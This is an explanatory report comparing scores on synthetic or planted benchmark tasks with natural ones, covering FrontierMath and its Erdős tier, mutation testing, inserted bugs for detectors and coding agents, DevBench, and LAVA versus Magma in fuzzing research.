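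Scores on FrontierMath's hardest tier rose very quickly. Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10 per cent in early 2026, GPT-5.5 later reached about 75 per cent, and Claude Fable 5 reached 88 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI.

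Part of the rise came from better answer keys. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a version of FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42 per cent of all problems. In Tier 4, it corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed 7. A model that solved a faulty problem correctly could have been marked wrong, so extrapolations from earlier scores partly reflected errors in the benchmark. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a company blog post, reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly unchanged.

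These errors are a reason to use planted answers, since few people can check an expert's solution to a very hard problem. Templates can be faulty too, as Yao and colleagues' lottery problem was, but an evaluator can check a template once for all the problems it produces.

OpenAI funded FrontierMath and can see many of the problems and solutions, which might have given its models an advantage. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* offers some evidence against this for GPT-5.2 Pro. On the old version, the model solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't.

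### From known answers to open problems

Open problems have no answer key, so *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) asks models to prove or disprove statements written in Lean, a programming language for proofs, and a program checks every step. Of the 68 statements, 50 come from an existing public library and the other 18 were written using AI. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős, chose the problems he considered most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would deserve a paper in a high-level journal.

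Five models each made one attempt at every problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours:

| Model | FrontierMath Tier 4 (per cent) | Erdős problems solved (of 68) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 | 2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 88 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | about 75 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 0 |

Astra's two solutions imply that the Erdős problems are about 7.2 units harder than Tier 4 on the Rasch scale. At that difficulty, the formula predicts that Fable 5 would solve 0.4 problems and GPT-5.5 would solve 0.2, so it is unsurprising that neither solved any. But nobody could have used Tier 4 scores to calculate that gap. If it had been 4 units, Astra would have solved about 43 per cent of the problems.

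Near-perfect scores are also weak evidence of how far a model's ability extends. Astra's 97.6 per cent apparently means that it solved 40 of the 41 Tier 4 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. With so few problems, its true failure rate on problems like these could plausibly be anywhere from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 8. Models at the two ends of this range would probably perform very differently on harder problems.

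Luck probably doesn't explain Astra's lead on the Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom had Astra try the two problems again with varying set-ups and budgets. Counting the original run, it solved one problem in all six attempts and the other in all four, always for less than $300. The other four models failed to solve either problem.

The extra attempts produced solutions to three more problems, at a total cost of over $220,000, but 172 completed attempts at 56 of the remaining problems produced no solutions. Astra's score of 3 per cent therefore reflects a few problems that it can solve reliably and a majority that it hardly ever solves, rather than a 3 per cent chance on each problem. Its Tier 4 score doesn't show which problems it can solve.

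Besides lacking known answers, the Erdős test differs from Tier 4 because it requires a proof in Lean and uses problems that Bloom selected for difficulty. The Lean requirement alone can be a large obstacle. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of an earlier AI solution to an Erdős problem about distances between points. The proof took 18 pages in ordinary language but 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because it relied on a deep theorem that Lean's library lacked. A model might find a correct argument but run out of money before formalising it.

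First Proof's second round gives some idea of how models do without having to use Lean, because referees judged ordinary written proofs. Mathematicians had already solved its ten problems in unpublished work. Adamczewski and Bloom note that for seven of them, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade. Having to write a proof therefore can't explain most of the drop from 97.6 to 3 per cent. It is unclear how much of the rest is due to Lean and how much to the difficulty of the problems.

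The budget probably matters less than it seems. OpenAI had not yet published Astra's prices, so the evaluators used another model's, which were about half as high. As a result, Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. The higher spending also allowed Astra to solve one more problem, for $405, but the official score excludes that solution.

### Open problems after September 2026

Two months later, by 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had been solved, according to the benchmark's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a collection of over 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month.

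On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of a function that governs how prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean. In the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certify that the proof is correct, after dozens of people compiled it and several independent programs checked it. Alpöge worked with an internal version of Claude. By his own account, summarised in IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he directed the project towards a promising approach, and Claude then made advances beyond his command of some of the mathematics.

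These results show that AI systems can now solve some very hard open problems, but not how often they succeed. Companies announce their successes and rarely publish everything they tried, what it cost or how much people helped. In January 2026, the success rate in a public database of attempts at Erdős problems was one to two per cent, with most successes on the easier problems, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.2 Pro solves another Erdős problem*. Seventeen solutions in two months can't be compared with Astra's two in September, because nobody has published how many attempts either set took.

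Success on open problems also depends on who is asking, which model they use and what they ask it. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes a claim that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable were later able to prove one of the ten results OpenAI had announced for Astra. If that is right, Sol's failure on all 68 Erdős problems doesn't mean that it can't solve open problems.

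### Ruling models out

Even if templated tests can't predict which model will solve a major open problem, they might still show which models aren't worth trying on harder work. Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved only 22.7 per cent of the AMC variants and 4.8 per cent of the AIME 2025 questions. The top three models on the variants were also the top three on the AIME, although in a different order. Astra came first on both Tier 4 and the Erdős problems, so someone who could afford only one attempt at an open problem would have done well to choose the Tier 4 leader.

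This is a reasonable way to use these scores, but the evidence for it comes from only six models in one comparison and three in the other. General capability would produce the same pattern, so the leaders' success doesn't show that templated problems measure anything specific to research. The rule works best when a capable model would hardly ever fail the easy test. At a generator's hardest settings, the rule could have excluded o4-mini from the AIME.

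Whether to rule out a model also depends on what the mathematician wants from it. GPT-5.5 had solved none of the 68 Erdős problems, but The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems, and mathematicians have mixed feelings* reports that Abhishek Saha, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, spent a day using GPT-5.5 Pro for routine research work that he thinks would previously have taken weeks. Adamczewski and Bloom add that solving problems is only part of research, and that finding the right question is often harder. Templated tests and lists of famous conjectures don't measure the ability to find the right question, because they supply it.

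## Injected bugs, generated programs and real software work

Research mathematics has few problems that are both natural and easy to mark, but software has thousands because public projects record reported bugs and the changes that fixed them. An evaluator can put a real bug back into a program by undoing its fix, then compare how tests, tools or models perform on real bugs and on bugs inserted by a generator.

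The results depend on how closely the inserted bugs resemble programmers' own mistakes in where they occur, how much code they involve and what symptoms they cause. For example, a generator might swap a plus for a minus, while a programmer might forget that a list can be empty.

### Mutation testing

Mutation testing estimates how many bugs a program's tests would miss. It automatically creates many copies of the program, called mutants, each with one small edit. The mutation score is the share of mutants that fail at least one test.

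The university lecture notes *Lecture 2* give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two numbers by checking whether a is less than b. A mutant that checks whether a is greater than b returns the larger number, and a test with 1 and 2 catches it. A mutant that checks whether a is less than or equal to b always returns the same result as the original, because either number is correct when they are equal, so it isn't a bug and no test can catch it. Yang and colleagues avoid this problem in *SWE-smith* by keeping only edits that break a test.

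Andrews (2005) compared mutants with real faults and with faults inserted by hand. The mutants resembled the real faults, but the hand-inserted faults seemed harder to detect. All the real faults came from a single C program of about 6,000 lines, so the study is weak evidence about software in general.

Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) ran a much larger study, *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* They searched the histories of five Java programs for changes that programmers had labelled as bug fixes. For 357 of the 1,179 candidates, they could reproduce the bug with a test and separate the fix from unrelated changes. They also made 230,000 mutants of the same programs.

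For each fault, the researchers compared two sets of tests that differed only in the one test that programmers had added or strengthened to expose it. If some mutants behave like the fault, the set with that test should catch more mutants. It did for 73 per cent of the faults, but the increase was often small, averaging only two mutants when the new test ran no lines of the program that the old tests had missed.

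For the other 27 per cent, the new test caught no additional mutants. Just and colleagues examined these 95 faults by hand and concluded that better mutation tools could imitate 32 of them, such as calls with two arguments in the wrong order. They saw no obvious way to imitate the remaining 63, of which 37 came from a faulty algorithm that the programmers had to change or rewrite. Another of the 63 was in code that checked whether either of two numbers was zero by testing whether their product was zero. The product of two large numbers can exceed the range of whole numbers the program can store and come out as zero, so the check sometimes gave the wrong answer.

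Just and colleagues then used 35,141 automatically generated sets of tests to check whether mutation scores predict how well tests detect real faults. Tests that run more of a program tend to catch both more mutants and more real faults, so the researchers compared pairs of sets using only the mutants in code that both sets ran. A set that caught the real fault had a higher mutation score than one that missed it about 66 to 81 per cent of the time, depending on the program. They concluded that researchers can use mutants in place of real faults when comparing sets of tests.

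### Controlling for the number of tests

A large set of tests will usually catch more mutants and more real faults than a small one, just as a generally capable model will usually do better on both synthetic and natural tasks. Papadakis, Shin and colleagues point out in *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (2018) that Just and colleagues had not controlled for the size of the test set. Papadakis's group sampled 10,000 sets of tests of varying sizes for each of about 300 real faults in nine C and Java programs. Most correlations between a set's mutation score and whether it caught the fault were between 0.35 and 0.75. Among sets of the same size, the correlations fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

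Mutation scores were still useful. Papadakis and colleagues compared the tenth of test sets with the highest mutation scores with random sets of the same size. Among faults where the difference was statistically significant, the top tenth were more likely to catch the fault, by an average of 11 percentage points for Java and 46 for C. The difference was not significant for the remaining faults, which included 40 per cent of the Java ones.

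A low correlation is compatible with a gain of this size. If half of all sets catch a fault, mutation scores are normally distributed, and the chance of catching the fault rises steadily with the score, a correlation of only 0.125 would mean that the top-scoring tenth of sets catch the fault 61 per cent of the time, a gain of 11 points. A correlation of 0.20 would give about 18 points, so the figure for the C programs suggests that the benefit there came mostly at the highest scores. Papadakis and colleagues favour this explanation.

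For half of the real faults in the study, at least one mutant failed almost exactly the same tests as the fault did. But fewer than 1 per cent of the mutants matched a fault this closely, so the mutation score was mostly based on mutants that bore little relation to the fault. A generator can therefore produce realistic bugs and still give a misleading score if it produces many more unrealistic ones and the evaluator counts them all equally.

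Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020) disagree with this way of controlling for size. In *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set Size*, they argue that size is not a confounding variable and include it in their analysis as one more factor. Programmers who want to catch more mutants usually have to write more tests. If those extra tests also catch real bugs, holding size fixed leaves out some of the benefit of aiming for a high mutation score.

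### Bug detectors that did well only on inserted bugs

Before large language models could review code, researchers trained smaller models to detect particular kinds of bug. They had too few real bugs to train on, so they inserted bugs into correct programs, often one per program, and tested the detectors on more inserted bugs of the same kind. The detectors often scored above 90 per cent on these tests, but when researchers ran them on real projects, fewer than one in ten of their warnings were correct.

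He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, looked for the cause by changing the test one step at a time. They trained a detector to find uses of the wrong variable in Python code, and it was nearly perfect on inserted bugs. Replacing these with real bugs from GitHub lowered its precision (the share of its warnings that were right) by 7 per cent and its recall (the share of bugs it found) by 56 per cent. Adding a large amount of correct code, as in a real project, then reduced precision to 3 per cent.

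The detector therefore had two separate problems. It missed many real bugs because they were unlike the inserted ones, and most of its warnings were wrong because real bugs are rare. The main test set that He and colleagues used for this kind of bug had 336 faulty functions and 61,539 correct ones. A detector trained only on inserted bugs found 35.4 per cent of the faulty functions, with a precision of 3.4 per cent. It therefore wrongly flagged only about 5 per cent of the correct functions. If half of the functions had been faulty, its precision would have been about 87 per cent.

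The rarity of bugs can also change which detector is better. Suppose one detector finds 90 per cent of bugs and wrongly flags 10 per cent of correct functions, while another finds 60 per cent and wrongly flags 1 per cent. In a planted test where half the functions are faulty, the first classifies 90 per cent of functions correctly and the second about 80 per cent. In a project where one function in 200 is faulty, 4 per cent of the first detector's warnings are right, compared with 23 per cent of the second's. A programmer who has to check every warning would probably prefer the second, although it scored lower on the planted test.

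He and colleagues' solution was to train the detector in two phases, first on inserted bugs and then on a few hundred real bugs among a great deal of correct code. As a comparison, they trained another detector in the same way but used inserted bugs in the second phase too. These are the results on real bugs, in per cent:

| Training | Wrong variable: precision | Wrong variable: recall | Wrong operator: precision | Wrong operator: recall |
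|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted bugs, half of functions faulty | 3.4 | 35.4 | 9.7 | 49.1 |
| Then inserted bugs, few functions faulty | 35.6 | 6.3 | 26.9 | 5.9 |
| Then real bugs, few functions faulty | 64.8 | 13.7 | 52.3 | 44.0 |

The last two rows differ only in whether the second-phase bugs were real. Using real bugs roughly doubled precision for both kinds of bug. Recall also doubled for wrong variables and rose more than sevenfold for wrong operators.

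He and colleagues also tried BugLab, which trains a second model to choose which bugs to insert, but this did not solve the problem. With a different type of detector, precision in detecting wrong-variable bugs was 1.2 per cent after training on BugLab's bugs and 1.3 per cent after training on random ones.

These detectors were much smaller than current models and had trained on the same kind of bug they were tested on. A general-purpose model that has never trained on bugs from the test's generator lacks that advantage, so its score on planted bugs should be less misleading. But developers now train coding models on large numbers of inserted bugs, which could bring the problem back.

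### Inserting bugs for coding agents

A coding agent gets a bug report and a whole project, and has to find and fix the bug. It doesn't have to decide whether there is a bug, so the rarity of real bugs matters less here, but the realism of the bug and the report still matters.

Most of the bugs in Yang and colleagues' collection, which covers 128 Python projects, are deliberate. *BugPilot* (Sonwane, White and colleagues, 2025) instead collects accidental bugs by asking a coding agent to add a feature to a project and keeping the cases where the agent breaks existing tests. Programmers also introduce bugs while trying to do something else, so these bugs should be more realistic in their location and size. A deliberate bug is often confined to one function, but a badly planned feature can affect several parts of a program.

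The length of the fix is probably the clearest difference between simple inserted bugs and real ones. If a generator changed one operator, an agent only has to change it back, while Just and colleagues' programmers sometimes had to rewrite an algorithm to fix a real bug. Inserted bugs in public projects may also be easier because the correct code was online before the generator broke it, so a model may have seen it in training and could restore it from memory. Undoing the fix for a real bug produces a fully realistic bug but has the same problem, because the fix is usually public too.

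The published comparisons between inserted bugs and real issues are mostly about training. Yang and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model solved 40.2 per cent of SWE-bench Verified after training on inserted bugs. Sonwane and colleagues report that training on 1,200 of their bugs gave results 2 per cent better than training on 3,000 bugs from other collections. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter model on their own bugs and existing collections together, and it solved 54.6 per cent of SWE-bench Verified.

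*Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) compares inserted bugs with real ones more directly. The same model was trained with the same method on *SWE-smith* and, separately, on SWE-Gym, a smaller collection of real issues. The inserted bugs gave slightly worse results on SWE-bench Verified, even though there were many more of them. The paper concludes that realistic data are inherently more effective than large amounts of synthetic data. This result gives limited support for that conclusion, because the difference was slight and the two collections also differ in their projects and in who wrote the bug reports. The paper's own collection consists of real-world data, and a model trained on it improved from 22.0 to 64.0 per cent.

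These experiments are better evidence of a shared skill than a correlation across models would be, because general capability can't explain why one model improves after training on inserted bugs. But the improvement may come from skills that have little to do with the bugs themselves. An agent also has to search a project, run tests and submit its changes in the right form, and it can practise this on any bug, realistic or not.

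Training results also can't show whether agents rank in the same order on inserted bugs as on real issues. Nobody seems to have published a large comparison, although one would be fairly simple to run. An evaluator could test a dozen agents on inserted bugs and real issues from the same projects, with bug reports written in the same style. If the rankings differed, she could replace the inserted bugs with accidental ones like Sonwane and colleagues' and check whether the rankings agreed more closely.

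### Generated exercises and output prediction

Many coding benchmarks use standalone exercises rather than projects. For EvoEval, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 rewrite the short exercises in HumanEval, for instance by adding requirements or combining two exercises into one. Models scored much lower on the new exercises than on the originals, and some dropped far more than others, which changed the ranking considerably. The effect was larger than that of templated variants in mathematics, probably because most of the rewritten exercises are different problems rather than the same problem with new details.

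CRUXEval (2024), by Gu and colleagues, tests whether models can predict what a short function returns for a given input, or find an input that gives a certain output. For example, if a function reverses a list and drops the last item, the input [1, 2, 3] returns [3, 2]. The answer key is reliable because it comes from running the function. Many models that scored well on HumanEval did not score correspondingly well on CRUXEval.

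Both studies compared their results with HumanEval, a set of short exercises, so they don't show how well either test predicts work on real projects. Output prediction scores may not be an especially good guide to that work, because an agent can run the code instead of predicting what it will do, and much of its job is deciding which code to look at.

Scores on a generated programming exercise could correlate highly with performance on real issues even if the exercise's resemblance to programming made no difference. Scores on AutumnBench, which uses coloured grids, correlated at 0.89 with SWE-bench Verified across six models. To show that the resemblance matters, a programming exercise would have to correlate more strongly than tests like AutumnBench do on the same models.

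### Tasks modelled on what developers do

To make its generated tasks realistic, *DevBench* bases them on telemetry, the records a tool keeps of how people use it. Researchers at Microsoft analysed over a billion uses of code completion, where a model suggests the next piece of code as a developer types. They identified six common types of task, such as calling an unfamiliar library or continuing a pattern. To protect users' privacy, they had GPT-4o write 1,800 new tasks in six programming languages rather than use anyone's actual code. Each task has a gap for the model being tested to fill.

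Two reviewers checked every task, and their reasons for rejecting some give some idea of how generated code differs from real code. Of the rejected tasks, 32 per cent were too tidy, like textbook examples, 28 per cent were too simple, 23 per cent ignored common errors and special cases, and 17 per cent were in the wrong category.

*DevBench* marks the answers in several ways. One is to run the completed program and see whether it passes its checks. Another is to have a language model, o3-mini, rate how relevant and helpful each suggestion is. The researchers tuned the instructions for this judge on 10,000 real suggestions that developers had accepted, rejected or edited, so its ratings are an indirect estimate of what developers want. These are the results for all nine models, with the judge's ratings averaged over the six languages:

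| Model | Passed the checks (per cent) | Judge's rating (out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 84.8 | 8.12 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80.6 | 8.98 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 79.7 | 8.56 |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.7 | 8.70 |
| GPT-4o | 77.2 | 9.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 75.3 | 9.04 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 72.0 | 8.80 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 66.4 | 8.02 |
| Ministral 3B | 48.6 | 7.95 |

The rank correlation between the two columns is only 0.27, and among the top seven models it is −0.57. The first figure is very uncertain because it is based on nine models, and its 95 per cent interval runs from about −0.48 to 0.79. Still, the task type made much less difference than the method of marking. When models were ranked by the share of checks passed, their rankings on the easiest and hardest of the six task types had a correlation of 0.95.

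It isn't obvious whether the checks or the judge's scores are the better guide to real use. In one Python task, the missing piece was a one-line comment. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead repeated a whole function that already appeared below the gap, and still passed the checks. This would have annoyed a developer, and a judge could mark the answer down for it. But the judge rated GPT-4o highest, the model that had written the tasks, and style can influence a judge more easily than a set of checks. *DevBench* reports that human ratings correlated strongly with the judge's on 150 suggestions, but a strong correlation across suggestions doesn't guarantee that the judge ranks similar models correctly.

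Some of the checks are also unfair. In another Python task, a class can already draw a histogram and a line chart, and the code below the gap adds a scatter plot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mistakenly wrote a second scatter plot. But the checks require a bar chart, which the code around the gap never mentions. A model that sensibly added a pie chart would also have failed.

Careful use of telemetry therefore makes the subjects of generated tasks more realistic, but it doesn't guarantee realistic marking. *DevBench* does not compare its rankings with rankings from a benchmark of natural tasks. The telemetry could provide a better test, since it records whether developers accepted each suggestion. A company with such records could check whether models that do well on the generated tasks also have more of their suggestions accepted.

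### When the natural benchmark is wrong

Comparisons like these assume that scores on natural tasks are accurate, which OpenAI's February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified gives reason to doubt. OpenAI examined 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4 per cent of the 138 had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI also estimated that about 30 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor, are broken.

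The 59.4 per cent figure doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because problems that models often fail are more likely to have faulty tests. It amounts to 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4 per cent, and there may be others among those OpenAI didn't audit.

Faulty tests don't necessarily change the order of the models. Suppose they make 30 per cent of tasks impossible, and two models solve 80 and 70 per cent of the rest. The models will score 56 and 49 per cent, so the better one still comes first. But the gap has shrunk from 10 points to 7, so chance is more likely to reverse the order. Like other noise, this lowers the correlation with even a very good synthetic test.

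Faulty tests are a worse problem if they affect some models more than others. A test may require a detail that the bug report never mentions, such as the name of a new function. A model that saw the original fix in training can supply the name, while a model that writes a different correct fix fails. OpenAI's audit found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, so this is a realistic possibility.

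For example, suppose model A can repair 80 per cent of bugs and model B 75 per cent, and 16.4 per cent of the natural tasks have faulty tests. If A fails all of these tasks but B has memorised enough of the original fixes to pass half of them, A scores 66.9 per cent and B 70.9 per cent. A synthetic test with new bugs in private code would correctly rank A first, but would appear to have failed because its ranking disagrees with the natural benchmark.

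The same faults can make a bad synthetic test look good. A model that remembers the original code has an advantage when an evaluator inserts bugs into popular public projects, and also when the natural benchmark consists of old issues from such projects. The two scores may then agree closely because both depend on memory, and neither would measure how well the model performs on a company's private code.

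An evaluator can reduce the problem by calculating the correlation only on natural tasks that someone has checked. Checking only the tasks that models fail, as OpenAI did, misses tests that are too lenient, because a model that passes with a wrong repair looks successful. Checking a random sample of both passes and failures would give a fairer estimate of how often tests are too strict or too lenient.

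## Injected vulnerabilities and real security flaws

Unlike a coding agent given a bug report, someone looking for security flaws doesn't know in advance that anything is wrong, and usually has to prove that a flaw is real by supplying an input that makes the program misbehave. The input must lead the program to the faulty code and meet the condition that triggers the fault. How hard this is depends on the flaw's reachability, meaning how far it lies from commonly run code and what an input must contain to trigger it. If injected flaws are easier to reach than real ones, a tool could find most of the injected flaws without being very good at finding real ones.

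Much of the evidence comes from fuzzing, a technique older than AI code review. A fuzzer runs a program on a huge number of inputs, usually made by randomly changing valid ones, and records any that crash it. Most fuzzers keep the inputs that reach new code and change those further, so they gradually explore more of the program.

### How LAVA inserts a flaw

LAVA, the tool by Dolan-Gavitt and colleagues, runs a program on an ordinary input and tracks each byte of that input to find bytes the program largely ignores. *An Empirical Study on Benchmarks of Artificial Software Vulnerabilities* (2020) describes these bytes as dead (they don't influence which code runs next), uncomplicated (the program hasn't modified them) and available at the point where LAVA needs them. LAVA then adds code that compares these bytes with a fixed number. If they match, the program reads or writes outside the memory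 it should be using, which normally makes it crash. Otherwise, it runs as before.

Because LAVA follows an actual run of the program, it can supply an input that triggers each flaw. But it can only put flaws along paths its inputs already reach. A tool that inserted flaws anywhere in the program would avoid this restriction, but it wouldn't show whether any input could trigger them.

The best-known collection of LAVA flaws, LAVA-M, consists of four small Unix programs with 2,265 flaws, all of the same kind. One program, `who`, contains 2,136 of them, so a fuzzer's total on LAVA-M depends mostly on how it does on that program. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that these flaws might not resemble real ones and noted that fairly simple techniques could find all of them. LAVA's creators had also said that much of their future work would be making the flaws look more like real bugs.

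### Bundt and colleagues' comparison

In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2021) studied whether a fuzzer's results on injected bugs carry over to real ones. Three of the five researchers had helped create LAVA. The team ran eight fuzzers on the four LAVA-M programs and 16 targets from Rode0day, a recurring competition to find injected bugs. Most experiments lasted 24 hours, but one lasted a week and another 28 days. In total, they used 733,000 hours of processor time.

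Most of the Rode0day bugs came from newer versions of LAVA, some of which make a bug harder to trigger by requiring three groups of bytes to satisfy an equation together. The fuzzers still found 828 of the 978 injected bugs. Of the 150 they missed, 96 were in one image decoder, where the injection tool had put bugs at the edge of the code that earlier inputs had reached. These bugs came with no triggering inputs, so they may have been impossible to trigger.

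Three of the programs also contained real bugs that people had publicly reported, at least 50 in all. The fuzzers found none of them:

| Program | Injected bugs found | Known real bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| file (identifies file types) | 72 of 72 | 0 of 4 |
| SQLite (a database) | 24 of 56 | 0 of 18 |
| tcpdump (analyses network traffic) | 59 of 76 | 0 of 28 |

To explain this, Bundt and colleagues counted how many steps each injected bug was from the program's main path, which they defined as the parts that fuzzers typically reached within an hour. Across the three programs, 172 of the 204 injected bugs were on the main path or one step away from it, including all of those in file. By contrast, a fuzzer had to get through at least two functions outside the main path to reach either of two real bugs in file.

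The researchers also had inputs that trigger 35 of the real bugs, so they could check how much of the code involved the fuzzers had run. The fuzzers had missed 34 per cent of it in SQLite but only 13 of 1,831 blocks in the file utility, yet missing those few blocks kept them from finding the bugs. The amount of code a fuzzer has run may therefore make it look much closer to finding a bug than it is.

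Distance also seems to matter among the injected bugs. Some in SQLite were around 200 steps from the main path, and SQLite was the only one of the three programs where the fuzzers found fewer than half of the injected bugs.

### Difficulty and order

The result of 0 out of 50 exaggerates the difference in difficulty between injected and real bugs. Bundt and colleagues mention that the tcpdump bugs required different startup settings from the ones they used, so no input could have reached the faulty code. Most of the real bugs also corrupt memory without causing an immediate crash. The researchers had left off AddressSanitizer, a tool that detects such errors, because LAVA's bugs crash the program without it. The fairest comparison may be the one for the file program, where the fuzzers found all 72 injected bugs and neither of the two real ones that could have shown up without AddressSanitizer.

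Even those two were unusual. The maintainers of file had been fuzzing it for years, so they had probably removed the easy-to-find bugs. The remaining bugs are therefore a fair sample of those left in well-tested software, but not of the mistakes programmers make. In a later experiment that Bundt and colleagues cite, improved versions of two fuzzers found three of file's four real bugs, but only occasionally and never more than one in a 24-hour run. Real bugs still seem considerably harder to find than injected ones.

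None of the eight fuzzers found any of the real bugs, so the experiment can't show whether injected bugs rank fuzzers in the same order as real bugs do. The fuzzer that found the most injected bugs might also have found the most real ones if the experiment had included easier real bugs.

The ranking of fuzzers on injected bugs is still open to doubt. AFL, a fuzzer that many later ones build on, found only 15 of 861 injected bugs on its own, but 655 when Bundt and colleagues gave it a list of the constants in each program's code. A fuzzer will almost never guess a four-byte number at random, because there are over four billion possible values. But LAVA writes the number it compares the input with into the program, where another tool can read it. A fuzzer's rank could therefore depend on whether the evaluator gave it such a list.

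Real flaws can also require an exact number, but that number needn't appear in the program. One old flaw in an image library, since fixed, depends on a particular image width that follows from a calculation, so a list of the code's constants wouldn't contain it.

QSYM, which found the most injected bugs in 10 of the 16 Rode0day programs, combines random changes with a solver that works out what an input must contain to take a given branch. This should help on real software too, but it's especially useful when an input must satisfy an equation to trigger the bug and the rest of the path is easy, which describes many of the injected bugs fairly well. For one bug in tcpdump that depended on such an equation, QSYM's median time was a little over two hours, while AFL needed about three days and a fuzzer called Angora under two minutes.

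### Real bugs put back into current code

Comparing how fuzzers rank on injected and real bugs requires real bugs that at least some fuzzers can find. For *Magma*, Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) took 118 real bugs from old reports and put them back into recent versions of seven widely used programs, including libraries that read images and documents. They added a check beside each bug to record when a run reaches the faulty code and when it meets the condition for the fault. Evaluators therefore know where each bug is, as they do with injected bugs, even though each one was originally a programmer's mistake.

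The checks show that a fuzzer can reach a flaw without triggering it. One bug in OpenSSL, a library for encrypted communication, took about ten seconds to reach but up to 20 hours on average to trigger. Hazimeh and colleagues tested seven fuzzers in ten 24-hour runs on each program. The fuzzers reached 74 of the 118 bugs and triggered 43. All seven consistently found 17 of these, so those 17 don't help to rank the fuzzers.

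Hazimeh and colleagues also ran the same fuzzers on LAVA-M, again ten times for 24 hours. The counts below are the distinct LAVA-M bugs that each fuzzer triggered across its ten runs:

| Fuzzer | LAVA-M bugs | Results on Magma |
|---|---|---|
| AFL++ | 936 | Similar to AFL on most programs |
| honggfuzz | 825 | One of the two best over 24 hours |
| AFL | 5 | Similar to AFL++ on most programs |
| FairFuzz | 5 | Significantly worse on three programs |
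| SymCC-AFL | 4 | Similar to AFL on most programs |
| MOPT-AFL | 3 | One of the two best over 24 hours, and the best over a week |
| AFLFast | 2 | Similar to AFL on most programs |

Someone choosing a fuzzer by its LAVA-M score would have picked AFL++ and rejected MOPT-AFL, which was the best fuzzer on real bugs in the longer runs. AFL++ found nearly 200 times as many LAVA-M bugs as AFL did, but the two did not clearly differ on most of the Magma programs. Honggfuzz did well on both benchmarks. The five fuzzers other than AFL++ and honggfuzz found so few LAVA-M bugs that their order there is mostly luck.

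Hazimeh and colleagues attribute the gap to LAVA-M having only one type of bug, which favours fuzzers with a special method for matching fixed numbers. This bias is more serious than a difference in difficulty because it gives some tools an advantage that doesn't help them much elsewhere. Making the numbers harder to match would lower the scores without necessarily improving the ranking of the tools.

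Program size may also contribute. *Fuzzing* (2022), which relates fuzzers' rankings to properties of the test programs, finds that AFL++ ranks higher as programs get larger, while libFuzzer ranks lower. A few small Unix programs could therefore be a poor guide to large ones even if all their bugs were real. The paper also finds that the starting inputs affect the ranking.

The order of fuzzers on real bugs also differs between a day and a week of running, so a test with injected bugs has no single correct order to predict. On Magma, honggfuzz was quicker than MOPT-AFL during the first 24 hours, but MOPT-AFL then triggered 11 more bugs that honggfuzz never triggered.

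Magma uses bugs that had already been found, which may favour tools similar to those that found them. When Hazimeh and colleagues published their results, they had a triggering input for only 54 of the 118 bugs, and some of the others may no longer be possible to trigger in the newer code. *The Impact of Magma* (Hazimeh, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) reports that code changes had made 57 of the 138 bugs in an expanded version unusable without repairs. After the update, AFL++ triggered 40 of 127 bugs in 24 hours, honggfuzz 28 and libFuzzer 10. By then AFL++ was ahead of honggfuzz on real bugs, but both the fuzzers and the programs had changed since the comparison with LAVA-M.

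*FIXREVERTER* (2022) is a compromise between LAVA and Magma. It searches a program for code that matches a common way of fixing bugs, such as adding a certain kind of check, and undoes the fix wherever an analysis of the code suggests that this would create a bug. The resulting bugs should resemble programmers' mistakes more closely than LAVA's do, and a tool can make many of them without anyone studying old bug reports.

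### Coverage and bugs found

Often a fuzzer finds no bugs. Researchers then tend to compare fuzzers by coverage, the amount of a program's code they run, because a fuzzer can't find a bug in code it never runs. Like an injected-bug score, coverage is a substitute for real bugs, but it can be measured without inserting bugs.

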